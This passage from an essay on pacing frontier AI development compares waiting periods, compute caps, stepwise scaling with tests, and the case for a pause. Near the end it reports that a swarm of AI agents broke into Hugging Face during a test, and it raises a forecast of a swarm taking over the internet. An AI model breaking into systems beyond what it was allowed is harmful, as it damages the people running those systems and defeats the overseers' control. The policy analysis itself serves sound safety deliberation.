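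| What the wait delays | 14-day wait | 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | about 2 months | Lifland |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The delays are short because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock point out that his waiting period wouldn't add that much time. Lifland calculates that delaying a single pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

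A longer wait would help more. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. But this rule doesn't address models that are dangerous by themselves. A company that built a model unexpectedly good at hacking could still release it, or have it stolen, during the wait. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. Lifland's estimates generously assume that the wait applies to each improvement.

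### Limits on computing power

A limit on the compute used in a single training run is easy to state, but it has become a poor trigger. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model using a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a company might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without exceeding that threshold in any single run. Anthropic has wanted lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ since June 2026, but better algorithms could eventually make that too high as well.

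Limiting the total computing power a company spends on research is more promising. Lifland and colleagues suggest requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for serving customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Since auditors might struggle to tell safety research from capability research, companies would have to publish the code and results from the 25 percent, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to hide capability research there, because its competitors could read it.

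This limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and it slows research into abilities that nobody has thought of. Suppose a company now spends half its compute on capability research, and the rule cuts that tenfold. If algorithmic progress depends on the square root of both labour and experiments, as Cotra assumed for Anthropic, it would fall to about a third of its former pace. But Cotra also estimated that AI has already multiplied research labour about tenfold, and another gain of that size would cancel the cut. The limit would therefore have to tighten as models improved. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government track general ability, for instance with the ECI and some private tests, and adjust the percentages.

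The rule would still not stop improvements that need little compute. Many of the prompts, tools and scaffolds that Davidson's team examined took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the model, and customers can build their own. Companies would also keep their chips, so if the rule ended, a company could switch them all back to capability research and progress would speed up sharply.

### Small steps with a full test after each

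Anthropic's 2023 policy came closest to this design, with a test at every fourfold gain in effective compute. Smaller steps reduce how far a model can grow between tests. If training stops during each test, they also limit the pace. With steps of a factor s and tests that take w weeks, effective compute can grow in a year by at most

$$G_{\max} = s^{52/w}$$

With six-week tests, and ignoring the time for training itself, the limits are:

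| Size of each step | Most growth in a year |
|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 1.25-fold | 6.9-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 34-fold |
| 2-fold | about 400-fold |

Steps of 1.25 would hold a company somewhat below the normal ninefold growth, while twofold steps would hardly slow it at all.

A new training method needs extra care because the first full-sized model trained with it could be far more capable than existing models. If researchers think the method might be ten times as efficient, they can start with a tenth of the compute used for their best existing model, test the result, and scale up from there. If the method turns out to be thirty times as efficient, the first model will be equivalent to one trained the old way with three times the compute of their best model, instead of the thirty times it would have been had they started at full size.

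Small steps in compute limit jumps in scale better than jumps in ability. In the Pythia experiments, models acquired a skill between two saved copies that were less than 1 percent of the training run apart. A full test after each step would find such a jump soon after it happened, if the testers had thought to look for that skill. Post-training can also improve a model without increasing the measured compute, so it would need its own steps and tests.

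### Pause now, or measure better?

thezvi quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which points on OpenAI's loss scale. That remark can be used to argue for stopping immediately. A limit is useful only if it comes before the danger. If nobody foresaw that groundbreaking mathematics would arrive at about 0.76, nobody has good grounds for placing the next danger at 0.69 rather than 0.73, which an existing model has already reached. And if a mistake could be catastrophic, developers shouldn't go any further until they know more.

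Davidmanheim bases that conclusion on the uncertainty and the size of the risk, and wants all training to stop until there are agreed rules. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, for somewhat different reasons. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to use a pause to show China that it is serious, and to try hard to negotiate an international deal.

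Yudkowsky's remark proves less than it seems to. OpenAI had kept its losses secret, so outsiders had no scale on which to make a prediction. They have one now and could start recording forecasts. However, the only sure way to check Pachocki's forecast for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is to train a model in that range, which a cautious limit would prevent. The remark also doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, so someone who thinks one is very unlikely at any achievable loss could agree with the remark and continue training.

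Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compared studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative, so he thinks researchers could now make good use of the time that slower progress would give them.

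Amodei's case for slowing down also relies on forecasting a particular ability. In July 2026, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. If abilities are as hard to predict as Yudkowsky suggests, that estimate could easily be too early or too late.

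This approach requires companies to know more about their models and outsiders to be able to check. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators and plans to have them monitor figures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. Lorica likewise thinks that this share and progress in monitoring AI systems deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Better measurement would shorten the time between a jump in capability and its discovery, but it wouldn't reveal an ability that nobody tests for.

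In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei claims careful choices can make the risks very small but doesn't argue for it. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to take this position because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of racing to build powerful AI while setting an example on safety. Amodei's need for the claim is a reason to examine it closely, but it doesn't make the claim false.

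A pause and a loss limit also share a problem that Stein-Perlman raised about Pachocki's milestone. Stein-Perlman says nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and he doesn't expect anyone to find out soon. Lifland's plan would let American companies resume without such evidence if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would go as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down by other means.
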